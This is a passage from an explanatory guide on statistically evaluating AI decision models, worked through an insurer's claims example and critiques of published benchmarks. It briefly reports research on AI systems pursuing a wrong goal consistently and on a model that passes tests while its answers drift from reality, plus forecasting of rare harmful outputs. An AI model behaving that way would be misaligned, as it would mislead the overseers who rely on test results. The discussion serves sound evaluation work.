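A test with very few sources can't show how much sources differ. Qiu therefore estimated the correlation from other data, such as ten earlier systems' results on the same benchmark, and used it to widen the intervals. On the tests with few sources, the widened intervals contained the true score 93–98% of the time. The insurer could similarly estimate ρ from customers who have made several household claims.

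### Variation between cases and between runs

Running the model on the same 40 claims again is cheap, but it adds less information than new claims would. Miller divides the variance of an average score (the square of its standard error) into two parts. With K runs of each case,

variance = (B + W/K) / n,

where B measures how much the model's chance of success differs between cases, and W measures how much its results vary between runs of the same case. More runs reduce only the second part. In Miller's example, where the chances of success are spread evenly between 0 and 1, two runs per case reduce the variance by a third and four runs reduce it by half, but no number of runs can reduce it by more than two thirds. Running the 40 claims a thousand times each would then be worth about as much as running 120 different claims once.

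A tester should therefore average the results for each case across its runs and calculate the interval from those averages. Treating 40,000 answers to 40 claims as 40,000 cases would make the interval far too narrow. Miller also advises against lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it picks its words, just to reduce variation between runs. Lowering it changes the behaviour being tested and may turn differences between runs into differences between cases, which more runs can't average out.

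Repeated runs still help measure how dependable a model is on each task. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 100 everyday tasks, such as choosing a restaurant from conflicting records. Each model attempted each task three times at three levels of reasoning effort, in up to five harnesses (the software through which a model reads files and acts). The best model, GPT-6 Astra, passed 62.5% of attempts. It passed at least one of three attempts 75.1% of the time, and all three only 48.8% of the time.

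If every attempt had the same 62.5% chance of success, whatever the task, GPT-6 Astra would have passed all three attempts about 24% of the time and failed all three about 5% of the time. It actually passed all three in about half of the sets of three attempts, failed all three in a quarter, and had mixed results in the remaining quarter, so success depended heavily on the task.

Some of the inconsistency may come from the grader. A language model marked 90 of the 100 tasks, and when it marked 40 unchanged answers repeatedly, it gave six of them both a pass and a fail. But Help Net Security's *macOS is becoming a proving ground for AI agents* (2026) describes a similar gap on MacAgentBench, where a fixed script marks the tasks. The best system solved 85.2% of tasks at least once in four attempts and 58.6% all four times. The lower figure matters more for an agent that does the same job unattended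 every night.

ShellBench has 53,100 runs, but they cover only 100 tasks. The top three models' pass rates are within 1.1 percentage points of each other, which is probably too close to rank them. When Koc and colleagues compared how often two models broke a safety requirement, the difference was 11.1 points, with a 95% interval of 6.4 to 16.1 points. If differences in pass rate are similarly uncertain, a 1.1-point lead could easily be due to chance.

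### Consistent and scattered errors

Repeated runs can also show whether a model keeps making the same mistake. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), a study by Anthropic researchers that they presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR, divides errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the tendency to pick a particular wrong answer, and variance is the tendency to pick answers inconsistently. *Error-incoherence* is the share of the error that comes from variance.

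Suppose the insurer runs the same claim ten times, the model can either pay or refuse it, and the right decision is to pay. If paying counts as 1 and refusing as 0, the error can be measured as the average squared distance from 1. A model that always refuses has an error of 1, all of it from bias. A model that refuses five times has an error of 0.5, made up of a squared bias of 0.25 and a variance of 0.25, so its error-incoherence is 50%. The first model may have learned a wrong rule, which the insurer could look for and correct, but the second may not have learned one.

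The researchers found that errors become more scattered as tasks get harder. They predict that advanced AI systems will be more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. Kinne (2026), in *The Blind Spot in AI Safety*, accepts the measurements but objects to this conclusion. Separating consistent errors from scattered ones requires a known right answer, and the researchers acknowledge that they need "well-defined targets". Kinne argues that this method therefore can't detect a model that is consistent and passes the usual tests while its answers gradually stop matching reality.

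The objection is sound, but it applies to any score that depends on an answer key. If the insurer's experts still follow the old rule, a model that makes the same mistake will show neither bias nor variance, and more runs won't reveal the mistake.

### Comparing two models on the same cases

The insurer's second model got 836 of the 1,000 claims right, against 853 for the first. Because both models decided the same claims, the insurer can ignore every claim on which both were right or both were wrong. Suppose only the first model was right on 60 claims, and only the second on 43. The difference is 17 claims, or 1.7 percentage points, and its standard error is about

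√(60 + 43) / 1,000 = 1.0 percentage point.

When the insurer pairs the two models' results on each claim, the 95% interval for the first model's lead runs from −0.3 to 3.7 points. If the insurer treated the results as two separate samples, the interval would run from −1.5 to 4.9. Pairing narrows the interval because some claims are easy for both models and others are hard for both, and those differences cancel out. Even so, the paired interval includes zero, so the insurer has not shown that the first model has the better average.

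On the new kind of asset, the second model got 22 of the 40 claims right and the first got 6. Suppose only the second was right on 18 of these claims and only the first on 2. If the models were equally good, each of these 20 disagreements would be equally likely to favor either model, and a split at least this uneven would occur about once in 2,500 tests. The 40 claims are therefore enough to show that the second model is better on this kind of asset, even though 1,000 claims did not settle which model has the better average.

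For less extreme results on small samples, Bowyer and colleagues recommend comparing models with a Bayesian method, because the usual paired intervals are too narrow here as well. The Bayesian method also gives the probability that one model is better than the other.

### False alarms among many slices

Suppose the insurer divides its claims into 20 slices and tests whether the model does worse on each than it does overall. If the model is in fact equally good on all of them, each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one is

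1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%.

By the same arithmetic, a model that guesses on all 20 slices has a 64% chance of seeming to beat random choice on at least one, which can give false reassurance.

The simplest correction is to divide the 5% by the number of tests, so each of the 20 slices is tested at the 0.25% level. This keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%, but makes real differences harder to detect. Telling a true rate of 30% from a baseline of 20% would take about 230 cases per slice instead of 110, and few slices with thin data have that many.

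The insurer could instead treat a result at the 5% level as a reason to collect new claims for that slice, as it did for claims without photographs. Retesting a few slices unnecessarily does less harm than missing one where the model fails. The insurer will also have fewer false alarms if it concentrates on the handful of slices it named before the test.

### Partial pooling and what it can hide

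*Partial pooling* draws the estimate for each slice towards the overall rate, most strongly for the smallest slices. One version adds d imaginary cases to each slice and assumes that the model decides them at the overall rate. For r right decisions out of n and an overall rate of m,

pooled estimate = (r + d × m) / (n + d).

Pooling makes sense for an insurer with 200 similar branch offices. If an office with four claims scores 25%, bad luck is the most likely reason. If the overall rate is 85% and d is 40, the office's pooled estimate is (1 + 34) / 44 = 80%. The estimate for an office with 400 claims and the same score would rise only to 30%, which would still justify alarm.

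The same calculation can hide the failure the insurer is looking for. With these values of d and m, the estimate for the new kind of asset would be (6 + 34) / 80 = 50%, more than three times the observed 15%, because 34 of the 40 right decisions counted would be imaginary.

Testers normally estimate d from how much scores differ between slices. Scores on the insurer's four kinds of claim differ so widely that d would be only about 1, and pooling would hardly change the 15%. But if the insurer split its car claims into 50 slices with similar scores, those slices would dominate the estimate, d would be large, and pooling would make the new kind of asset look much better than it is.

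Partial pooling assumes that nobody had a reason before the test to expect the model to do worse on one slice than on another. Thin training data are such a reason, so the insurer should pool slices only within the same coverage band and report the unpooled rate and its interval next to every pooled estimate.

### Failures too rare to appear in the test

Suppose the model makes no errors in n cases. Its true error rate could still be above zero. If that rate were f, the chance of seeing no errors would be (1 − f)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when f is about 3/n. The 95% upper limit on the error rate is therefore about 3/n, a result known as the *rule of three*. To claim an error rate below 1%, the insurer needs about 300 cases without an error. If one error occurs in those 300, the limit rises to about 1.6%, and the insurer would need about 475 cases in total, with no second error, to support the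 same claim.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) write in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that critical systems typically have to fail less than once in a billion uses. By the rule of three, showing this by testing alone would take three billion uses without a failure, which is impractical. Engineers of conventional systems therefore also rely on a thorough understanding of how the system works, which Bloomfield and Rushby consider infeasible for AI at present.

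Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to get more information from the same test by estimating the *probability* that an input leads to a failure, rather than recording only whether it did. They estimate this either from many runs or from the probabilities that the model assigns to its words. An input with a failure probability of one in 10,000 may never produce a failure in an ordinary test, but if a model decides 10,000 claims with that failure probability, the chance of at least one failure is 63%.

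The method takes the ten highest failure probabilities in the test and extends their trend to a larger number of inputs. It assumes that a plot of −ln(−ln p) against ln n is a straight line for large n, where p is the highest failure probability expected among n inputs. In an invented example, the highest failure probability is 10⁻⁴ among 100 claims and 10⁻³ among 1,000, so the size of the exponent falls by a quarter, from 4 to 3. On a straight line, it falls by another quarter with each further tenfold increase in claims, to 2.25 for 10,000 and about 1.7 for 100,000. The highest failure probability among 100,000 claims would then be about 2%.

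Jones and colleagues tested this with requests for instructions on making dangerous chemical and biological substances. Using 100 to 1,000 requests, they forecast the highest probability of a harmful output among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the requests, was too low 72% of the time. The models were 2024 versions of Claude, and most of the experiments measured the probability of a specific harmful text or keyword rather than of a full, usable answer.

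A factor of ten is a wide margin, and a forecast that is too low falsely reassures people. The result depends on only ten inputs, so a different sample can change it considerably. A small test may also contain none of the extreme inputs that determine the trend.

The method also assumes that future inputs come from the same population as the test cases. It could help the insurer estimate how often rare errors will occur among next year's car claims if next year's accidents resemble this year's. If the insurer starts to cover boats, it can't use a trend fitted to car claims to forecast how often the model will fail on boat claims.

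## Judging published tests of decision models

An insurer that starts to cover boats can ask a decision model about boat claims the same day, even if the model's training data contain none. Researchers have published many tests of decision models since September 2026, including the MMDM benchmark and the comparison with ZeroPoint discussed earlier. Few of these tests establish whether their cases were unfamiliar to the models.

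### Thirty-six data sets in one average

*General Decision Models* (Duan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) introduces JEVal, a benchmark assembled from 36 existing data sets in ten fields, such as law, medicine and choosing tools for an agent. The accuracy figures cover the 10,938 of its 11,257 cases that don't ask for a score on a scale. The seven best of 25 configurations were within three percentage points of one another. GPT-6-Luna, a general language model, led with 80.9%, and Jev scored 78.4%.

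The average combines results that differ in a way that matters to an insurer. Decision models did best when the input contained the evidence, as in questions about long documents. In medicine, finance and law, the best decision model was three to six points behind the best language model. The first result is more relevant to a claim that can be decided from the attached policy than to one that depends on a statute the model has to know.

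The main table has no random baseline, although the multiple-choice questions have between 2 and 255 options. No configuration scored above 54% on predicting personal preferences, but readers can't tell how weak that result is without a baseline for that field.

JEVal's cases also come from existing data sets. Where a data set had no official test cases, Duan and colleagues took its validation or training cases, which some developers may have used to train their models. JEVal shows how broad a model's skills are, but it therefore reveals little about how well the model decides where its training data are thin.

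Duan and colleagues also wrote new questions with known probabilities. In 100 of them, the model was told how common each of four labels was and had to say which one a hidden item had. Jev chose the most likely label every time, but gave it an average probability of 89%, when the true average was 36%. On JEVal, Jev's expected calibration error was only 5.3%. A model can look well calibrated on public tests and still greatly overstate probabilities in a simple case where the tester knows them.

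They then tested Jev inside an agent that serves simulated customers of a shop and an airline. The agent completed 77.6% of tasks when a language model made all the decisions, but 66.1% when Jev chose each next action. With Jev, the median time per task fell from 267 to 161 seconds. Tasks took about 13 turns on average, so one bad choice could cause problems in many later turns. Some failures came from wrong actions and others from empty responses where the two models connected, and the researchers could not identify a main cause.

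### Models that had trained on the benchmark

In *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models*, Rafe and Das (2026) sent the same requests to eight decision models and four language models. They also tested conventional classifiers trained on each task's examples. One task was to name which of six emotions a social-media post expressed, so random choice would get about 17% right.

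| Model | Trained on the emotion data set | Emotion data set | GoEmotions |
|---|---|---|---|
| decider-2b | Yes | 80.3% | 61.8% |
| this-that-model-1.0 | Yes, through decider-2b | 80.5% | 61.2% |
| Kev-9B | No | 52.8% | 60.8% |
| Jev | Not disclosed | 50.4% | 60.4% |
| DeBERTa-v3-large, a trained classifier | Yes, separately for each task | 93.8% | 75.6% |

The first two models led Jev by about 30 points on the data set used to train decider-2b. The lead vanished on GoEmotions, which covers the same emotions with different posts and labels. Decider-2b also scored 80.3% on the 468 posts whose text did not appear in its training data, so copied test items don't explain the lead. The labels in the first data set came from hashtags, and decider-2b had probably learned how people use those hashtags, which a search for leaked items would not have detected.

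A small classifier trained on the task's own labels was the most accurate model on most tasks. An insurer with thousands of past car claims should therefore consider one, but it can't train one for a kind of asset with no past claims.

Some of the other results look weaker when compared with a baseline. In one task, models predicted whether an online discussion would turn into a personal attack, which happened in half the cases. Jev got 55.8% right, a chance-adjusted score of 0.12. On a set of simulated office decisions, a baseline that ignored the input got 47.0% right, and three of the eight decision models did worse. The right answers in that set came from another language model, so even a high score would show only agreement with that model.

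Rafe and Das also changed the options while keeping the inputs the same. Jev identified 99.0% of requests correctly when there were 5 possible kinds and 91.3% when there were 150. The English version of another model, Laya, fell from 85.2% with 20 options to 2.0% with 50, because the longer list exceeded its input limit and it lost the descriptions of the options. When the testers swapped the names "yes" and "no" between two descriptions, Jev changed its answer in about half of the office decisions. When the names were digits or random letters, swapping them changed fewer than 3 in 100 answers. An insurer that calls an option "approve" but describes it as "send to a specialist" could therefore get many wrong decisions.

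Training on one kind of task can also make a model worse at others. In *LLM-as-Jev*, Li and Wagle (2026) trained a small general model, Qwen3.5-4B, to identify what users want. Its accuracy on Banking77, which has 77 kinds of bank enquiry, rose by 7.7 points, but its score on a broader test called JevBench fell by 6.5. Without extra training, Qwen3.5-4B scored 81.4% on JevBench's 231 public questions, while a version that other developers had adapted for decisions scored 79.7%. The original model is therefore a useful baseline for any decision model built from a general one. In Rafe and Das' study, Kev-9B beat the model it was built from by 14.9 points on office decisions and 12.2 on identifying requests.

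### Rules that the option names leave out

*Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* (Šuppa and Kopčan, 2026) replaced the model in each of 24 published language-processing papers with Jev, keeping the original test cases, label definitions and measures. On 12 of 46 test sets, Jev beat the original paper's method or scored at most 0.5 points below it.

The strength of the methods Jev was compared with explains much of this result. Jev matched or beat the paper's method on only 4 of the 38 test sets where that method had trained on the paper's own labels, but on all 8 of the others. The sample also makes Jev look weaker than a random selection of papers might, because Šuppa and Kopčan chose 15 of the 24 papers as likely hard cases.

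They assigned one main cause to each of the 34 test sets on which Jev fell short.

| Main cause | Test sets |
|---|---|
| A labelling convention that the label's name does not state | 18 |
| A very large list of options | 4 |
| Probabilities too coarse for the paper's method | 1 |
| Other or unclear | 11 |

In one set of hateful posts, the annotators also used the label "Incitement to Violence" for posts that promoted hate groups. Jev gave the label to 85 posts and the annotators gave it to 150, so Jev seems to have applied the label literally. The posts may have resembled its training data, but it had no information about the rule that determined the right answer. An insurer would have the same problem if its staff used "refuse" for claims that merely lacked a document.

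Choosing from a long list is hard when the names on it give little indication of how to apply them. One task was to rank 737 techniques for attacking computer systems. Jev put a correct technique first in 44% of cases, compared with 77% for the paper's method, which had learned from labelled examples.

A model's score can depend heavily on the measure used. Jev picked the right option 92.6% of the time but scored 0 on the paper's measure, because it rounds probabilities to two decimals, which turns very small ones into zero. The paper's method breaks down if the right option gets a probability of zero in more than 1% of the cases used to set it up.

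The list of causes is less certain than the scores. A language model drafted it and one of the researchers checked it, with only moderate to good agreement (a kappa of 0.67, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). Šuppa and Kopčan also tested the main explanation, unstated conventions, by adding sentences that stated them. This raised scores by 2.5 points, while fully rewriting the questions and tuning them on labelled examples raised scores by 14.4. Unstated conventions clearly matter, but they may not account for most of the shortfall on those 18 test sets.

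### Collecting items when the exit is open

Bailo (2026), in *System Switch*, tested decision models on the shooting game Doom. Every half second, the model receives a written description of the situation and chooses a command, such as attacking an enemy, collecting an item, opening a door or going to the exit. A fixed set of rules, the *oracle*, determines the right answer. Bailo collected 600 of these situations from 42 new games, divided equally among those where the right answer was to attack, collect an item, open a door or go to the exit.

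The next table shows accuracy with the game's own order of options and with a random order. The last column gives the share of a model's errors that consisted of choosing an item to collect, and compares it with random errors:

collecting bias = share of errors that chose an item / share expected if errors were random.

| Model | Game's order | Random order | Errors that chose an item (bias) |
|---|---|---|---|
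| Kev 9B | 60% | 50% | 92% (1.7) |
| Strands Decider 2B | 59% | 38% | 97% (1.8) |
| Laya, base version | 56% | 49% | 83% (1.7) |
| Clef-Flash | 54% | 54% | 92% (1.7) |
| Kev 4B | 40% | 39% | 98% (1.8) |
| Kev 0.8B | 29% | 39% | 56% (1.1) |
| Julia-1 | 14% | 9% | 91% (1.8) |
| Laya-v3, trained for the game | 59% | 59% | 61% (1.2) |
| doomGemma, trained for the game | 86% | 85% | 43% (0.8) |
| Always the first option | 41% | 14% | |

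Choosing uniformly at random would get about 14% right. But the first option in the game's own order was right 41% of the time, so always picking it would have beaten three of the nine untrained models (the table shows seven of the nine).

About half of the available options were items, so random errors would often land on one. Eight of the nine untrained models wrongly chose an item 1.6 to 1.8 times as often as random errors would have. They chose the exit in only 0–35% of the situations where the oracle would leave. Even when an item was the right choice, they picked the right one only 15–55% of the time.

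The averages don't show these differences. The base version of Laya was right in 98% of the fights but in none of the situations where it should have left. Kev 4B was right 40% of the time overall but failed in all 150 situations that called for opening a door.

The game lists items near the top, just after enemies, so a preference for early options could have produced the collecting bias. Shuffling the options removed the bias only for Julia-1, which rules out position as the main cause for the other models. Shuffling did lower Strands Decider's accuracy by 21 points, because it often picked whichever option came first.

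Shuffling doesn't show what did cause the bias. The models may have learned from general writing about games that picking things up is good. They may also have followed a different but reasonable strategy. The oracle collects only what the player needs, and Bailo accepts that a sensible player could disagree with it. Reasoning before answering seems to help somewhat. It reduced the bias of Qwen3.6, a larger language model, from 1.8 to 1.4.

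#### A misleading validation score

Laya-v3 had scored 72.5% on the validation set that came with it, but only 58.5% on the new questions, about the same as the untrained versions of Laya. The earlier score corresponds to 58 right answers out of 80, which gives a Wilson interval of 62% to 81%. Bailo's interval for the new score is 47% to 70%, so the size of the fall is uncertain.

The two sets also contain different mixes of situations. Only 5 of the 80 validation questions called for opening a door, compared with a quarter of the new ones. Laya-v3 got 39% of the new door questions right. If door questions had been as rare in the new set as in the validation set, its score would have been about 63%, assuming the other three kinds were equally common. The change in mix may explain about 5 of the 14 points.

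The new questions were still fairly familiar, because all 42 games used the same map. doomGemma scored 96.3% on the validation set and 86.0% on the new questions, but in an earlier test by Bailo, its skill did not carry over to another map. Testing an insurer's model on new claims from the same branch office would be a similarly limited change.

#### From questions to play

Bailo also had models play the game 33 times, for three minutes each, and none reached the exit. The base version of Laya answered 56% of the test questions correctly, but on its own it stood still throughout all three of its games. It started moving when a simple rule made it explore whenever it was unsure or stuck. The oracle never chooses to explore, so a model could not earn credit on the test questions for exploring, the decision that helped most in play.

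Laya's confidence was more useful than its choices. It gave a randomly chosen right answer a higher stated probability than a randomly chosen wrong one 89% of the time. When both answers came from the same kind of situation, this fell to 52%, about the same as chance. So its confidence helped identify the kinds of situation it handled badly, but not the wrong answers within each kind. When Qwen3.6 answered the 30% of questions on which Laya was least confident, accuracy rose from 56% to 75%. The same procedure did not improve accuracy with Strands Decider, whose confidence was hardly informative.

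### Landing a spacecraft from a description

Khan, Dixit and colleagues (2026), in *The Blindfolded Controller*, gave the decision model d3-turbo written descriptions of seven control tasks. In Lunar Lander, the model receives a spacecraft's position and speed and a description of what each engine does, then chooses which engine to fire, if any, 50 times per simulated second. Without any training in the simulator, it landed successfully in 18 of 20 attempts (a Wilson interval of 70% to 97%). The paper mainly compared d3-turbo with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method, which learned each task from scratch. Scores for random actions would have shown how much of each task a model could complete by luck.

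Having no training in the simulator is different from having thin training data. Lunar Lander is a standard reinforcement learning exercise, and the web contains many explanations and solutions, so d3-turbo may have learned about the task from text. The description also included a short hint about strategy.

The ablations show that the model needed more than a familiar task to succeed. In Mountain Car, another standard exercise, it had to get a car up a hill, but when given only the names of the actions, it pushed right at every step and never reached the goal. In a task with several rooms, it failed all 100 attempts when given raw measurements instead of a description. Success depended on the description, but the ablations don't show whether the model could have used an equally good description of a task it knew nothing about.

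A base-novel pair would test this better. The experimenters could swap the effects of the left and right engines, describe the change accurately, and compare the landing rates. They should also try several descriptions, since 52 of 69 changes to the original description led to fewer or different landings in a trial of five episodes. The 18 landings reflect both d3-turbo and one carefully developed description, so they are weak evidence about boat claims that an insurer describes in its own words.

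### Catching attacks with few false alarms

The e-mail security company Abnormal tested 40 models on 1,985 artificial e-mails based on difficult real ones. It ranked the models by the average of three measures: how well a model sorts mail into four kinds, how well it names the type of attack, and how many attacks it catches at 95% precision, meaning that 95% of the e-mails it flags are attacks.

Abnormal considers a stricter measure, the share of attacks caught at 99% precision, more useful in practice because each false alarm removes a legitimate message from someone's inbox. Most models, including every open decision model the company ran itself, caught only a small fraction of the attacks at that level. One language model matched OpenAI's Decisions API on average over all precision levels but fell far behind it at 99%.

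Abnormal then trained the open model kev-4b on 60,000 other examples. The share of attacks it caught at 99% precision rose from 7% to 66%, the highest of any model. But its score for naming the type of attack fell from 68 to 37. The runner-up mentioned in the company's notes, Claude Sonnet 5.5, caught 50% of attacks. Abnormal acknowledges that the two models' confidence intervals overlap widely.

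The company also calculated precision as if half of all mail were attacks. At that ratio, catching 66% of attacks with 99% precision means flagging about 0.7% of legitimate mail. If only 100 of 100,000 e-mails were attacks, the model would flag about 66 attacks and 660 legitimate messages, a precision of 9%. The real figure could be much better because ordinary mail is probably easier to recognise than these test cases, but 99% precision can't be assumed for an inbox.

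The e-mails were not public, so they are unlikely to have been in the models' training data. But Abnormal had them generated, chose the measures, trained the best-performing model and sells this kind of detection. Outsiders would need to test the models on e-mails from another source before relying on the ranking.

### Makers' claims beside other tests

Almeida, whose company makes Jev, presents Jev's probabilities as a way to tell which answers to trust. Other tests support this only on some tasks. Abnormal found Jev the best calibrated of its 40 models. Rafe and Das measured a calibration error of 3.2% when Jev sorted requests into 150 kinds, but 25.1% over four tasks from social science. Jev also gave a probability of 89% to options with a true probability of 36%. An insurer therefore has to check the probabilities on its own kinds of claim.

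Settings that developers choose to improve calibration can make it worse. Kev-9B comes with an adjustment that makes its probabilities less extreme. On questions with 150 options, the adjustment raised the model's calibration error from 5.1% to 37.7%, probably because the developers had tuned it on questions with few options.

Makers also choose which tests to publish. According to Rafe and Das, Cloudflare's developers compared their Clef models with rivals on benchmarks that included Banking77 and CLINC-150, the source of the 150 kinds of request. Both are public and were in the training data of some competing models. Šuppa and Kopčan used a wider range of 45 test sets, and Clef fell into the same broad performance group as Jev on 39 of them.

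Academic researchers can also have a stake in the results. Duan and colleagues built both the JEVal benchmark and a decision model, SII-Decision-27B, which scored 79.2% on JEVal against Jev's 78.4%. They trained the model on public data sets from several of the fields that JEVal covers. On newly written questions, it scored about seven points higher than it had before this training, which is better evidence that the training worked than a lead of less than one point on their own benchmark.

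### A checklist for reading a test report

1. Find out who wrote the cases and who supplied the right answers, and whether either of them sells or built a tested model.
2. Look for the training data of each model. Check for the benchmark's own training set and for data with the same labelling habits, as well as for copied test items.
3. Ask what was new about the "unseen" cases. New games on the same map differ less than a new map or a new game.
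4. Compare each score with random choice, the most common answer, the first option and the untrained original model.
5. Read the results for each kind of case, and check whether their shares in the test match your own.
6. See whether the testers changed the order, names and number of the options.
7. Check the probabilities separately from the choices, on tasks like yours.
8. Recalculate precision for the share of attacks, frauds or other rare cases that you expect.
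9. Look for the number of cases and the confidence intervals before accepting a ranking.

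## Using the measured rate to decide what the model may decide

Once the insurer has measured its model on its own claims, it can decide which claims the model may settle alone and which must go to a person. The choice depends on how often the model is right, how much a wrong decision costs, and how much it costs to ask a person.

### The referral threshold

Suppose a wrong decision on the new kind of asset costs 20, as before, a right one costs 0, and passing the claim to a specialist costs 2. If the model's probability of being right is p, letting it decide has an expected cost of (1 − p) × 20. This is less than 2 only if p exceeds 90%, so the model should pass on any claim where its probability of being right is lower. In general,

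threshold = 1 − (cost of referral / cost of a wrong decision).

The cost of referral has to include the specialist's own errors. If a wrong decision costs 20, the specialist's time costs 1, and specialists get 5% of these claims wrong, referral costs 1 + 0.05 × 20 = 2. If they got 30% wrong, referral would cost 7, and the accuracy the model needs to decide these claims itself would fall from 90% to 65%.

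The next table applies the rule to the insurer's claims. It divides household claims by whether they include photographs and uses the rates from the retest.

| Kind of claim (invented data) | Cost of an error | Cost of referral | Threshold | Measured rate (95% interval) | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 1 | 0.2 | 80% | 92% (90–94%) | Model |
| Household, with photographs | 1 | 0.2 | 80% | 95% (86–98%) | Model |
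| Household, without photographs | 1 | 0.2 | 80% | 62% (49–73%) | Person |
| Under a rule one month old | 5 | 0.5 | 90% | 55% (43–67%) | Person |
| On a kind of asset never insured before | 20 | 2 | 90% | 15% (7–29%) | Person |

For the last two kinds of claim, 60 and 40 cases are enough to justify referral, because both intervals end far below the 90% threshold. The insurer can refer these claims without knowing whether the model beats chance on them. Letting the model decide takes stronger evidence, because the whole interval should lie above the threshold.

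### Confidence on unfamiliar claims

The table treats all claims of one kind alike. If the model outputs a probability that each decision is correct, the insurer could instead let it settle the new-asset claims where that probability is above 90%. This works only if the model is well calibrated on these claims.

Suppose the model assigns a 95% probability to being right on each of 25 of the 40 new-asset claims but is right on only 5 of them. If those probabilities were accurate, the expected cost of letting it decide the 25 claims would be 25 × 0.05 × 20 = 25. Its 20 errors instead cost 400, while referring all 25 claims would have cost 50.

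Good calibration over all claims can't rule this out, because most of them are car claims. The insurer should count how many the model gets right among new-asset claims where its stated probability exceeds the threshold. If the model gets 29 out of 29 right, the insurer can be fairly confident that the true rate is above 90%, since a model with a rate of 90% would do this less than 5% of the time. If the model makes one error, the insurer needs 46 claims in total to reach the same conclusion. Until then, the insurer should refer every new-asset claim, however confident the model is.

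Using confidence to decide which cases to refer to a person can also fail because the person is no better than the model. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, compared GPT-5-mini with people they recruited online. On 952 test questions, the model was right 68.9% of the time, and the people's majority answer was right 49.9% of the time. Using confidence to choose between the two answers raised accuracy only to 69.3%, even though the researchers had adjusted the confidence scores to improve their calibration.

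The model's confidence was similar on its right and wrong answers, so it was little help in deciding when to ask a person. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of questions, so even referring exactly those questions to people would have raised accuracy to only about 78%. On a set of questions where the model was least confident, people without help got 28.4% right and the model got 37.7%. An insurer's specialists may do much better than these participants, but the insurer would have to test them on the same claims as the model to find out.

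### When the mix of claims changes

The two kinds of claim with thin training data make up 10% of the insurer's test. The model gets 39% of them right, and 814 of the other 900 claims, or 90.4%. If the new products sell well and the thin claims rise to 40% of the total, the average becomes

0.6 × 90.4% + 0.4 × 39% = 69.8%,

down from 85.3%, although the model decides each kind of claim exactly as well as before. The average loss per claim rises from 0.90 to about 3.3. This assumes that the proportions within each of the two groups stay the same.

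The insurer should therefore grant or withhold permission separately for each kind of claim, rather than for the model as a whole. It can also recalculate the average every month from each kind's current share of claims, without running a new test. It needs a new test when the claims *within* a kind change, for example because it starts to insure much older houses.

Hospitals have had similar trouble with models that did well before deployment. *NAVIGATE‐AI Nursing Framework*, a review of AI in nursing, cites research in which models performed substantially worse when hospitals used them at several sites. These included models for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection.

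### Predicting accuracy before the answers are known

When a new kind of claim arrives, experts may need weeks to supply enough right answers for a test. Researchers have developed methods that predict a model's accuracy on new cases without those answers. Most rely on agreement between models, the model's confidence, or how far the cases are from known data.

Agreement methods estimate accuracy from how often models give the same answer, as described earlier in connection with accuracy on the line.

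One confidence method, Average Thresholded Confidence (ATC), starts from cases with known answers. If the model gets 85% of old household claims right, the tester finds the level that its confidence exceeds on 85% of those claims, say 0.7. If its confidence exceeds 0.7 on 60% of new boat claims, ATC predicts that it will get 60% of them right.

COTT, a distance method, compares the model's predicted answers for new cases with the right answers in known data. A large difference suggests low accuracy. The method assumes that each right answer makes up about the same share of the new cases as of the known data, so a rule that makes refusals much more common could mislead it.

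Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ODP-Bench*, tested ten such methods on 29 data sets, 27 of images and two of text, with 1,444 trained models. For each data set, they ranked the models by predicted accuracy and by true accuracy, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. They called a method effective on a data set if the correlation exceeded 0.7.

| Unfamiliar cases (data set) | Agreement | Confidence (ATC) | Distance (COTT) | Effective methods, of 10 |
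|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificially damaged images (CIFAR-10-C) | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 9 |
| Cells from other experimental batches (RxRx1) | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 6 |
| Online comments (CivilComments) | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.54 | 3 |
| Wildlife seen by other cameras (iWildCam) | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0 |
| Tumours from another hospital (Camelyon17) | −0.64 | 0.30 | 0.67 | 2 |
| Chest X-rays of ill women (CheXpert) | −0.53 | 0.05 | −0.85 | 1 |

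Most methods did well on artificially damaged images, which earlier studies had mainly used. Natural differences were much harder, and no method worked on all the data sets.

The theory behind the agreement method requires well-calibrated models. On the cell images, the models were badly calibrated, but agreement ranked them almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.979. Yu and colleagues conclude that the method doesn't necessarily depend on calibration. Another method, which compares average confidence on new and known cases, had a correlation of −0.74 on the same images, so it tended to rank the better models lower.

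On each of three data sets in which the unfamiliar cases broke a spurious correlation, at most one of the ten methods was effective. In one data set, most blond people in the training photographs were women, and models tended to label blond men as not blond with high confidence. The methods worked much better on single categories of object without such a correlation.

The insurer's new rule could cause the same failure. Several models trained on claims under the old rule would probably agree, be confident, and produce a familiar mix of decisions. All three kinds of method would then estimate high accuracy, even if most of the decisions were wrong.

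The insurer also can't tell from a good ranking whether a model passes its threshold. A method could put 30 models in the right order and still overestimate each one's accuracy by 20 percentage points. These results come mainly from image classifiers and may not hold for large language models. The insurer can treat a low predicted accuracy as a reason to collect correct answers sooner, but a high one isn't enough reason to let the model make decisions.

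### Outcomes seen only for the decisions taken

Meeting the threshold doesn't show that the model improves on what the insurer does now. The realistic alternative is usually a person, or a person who sees the model's advice, so the insurer needs to compare the model with both.

Real outcomes don't reveal every wrong decision. If the insurer pays a fraudulent claim, it may later discover the fraud, but if it refuses an honest one, it may never find out. Statisticians call this the *selective labels problem*, because the decision determines which outcomes anyone sees. Counting known errors would therefore favour whoever refuses the most claims.

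*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) shows that a randomised trial can still measure the effect of advice. In the trial, a person makes every decision but receives the AI's advice only on randomly chosen cases. The invented results below apply this design to an insurer that eventually detects every fraudulent claim it pays.

| Result per 1,000 claims (invented data) | Staff alone | Staff with advice |
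|---|---|---|
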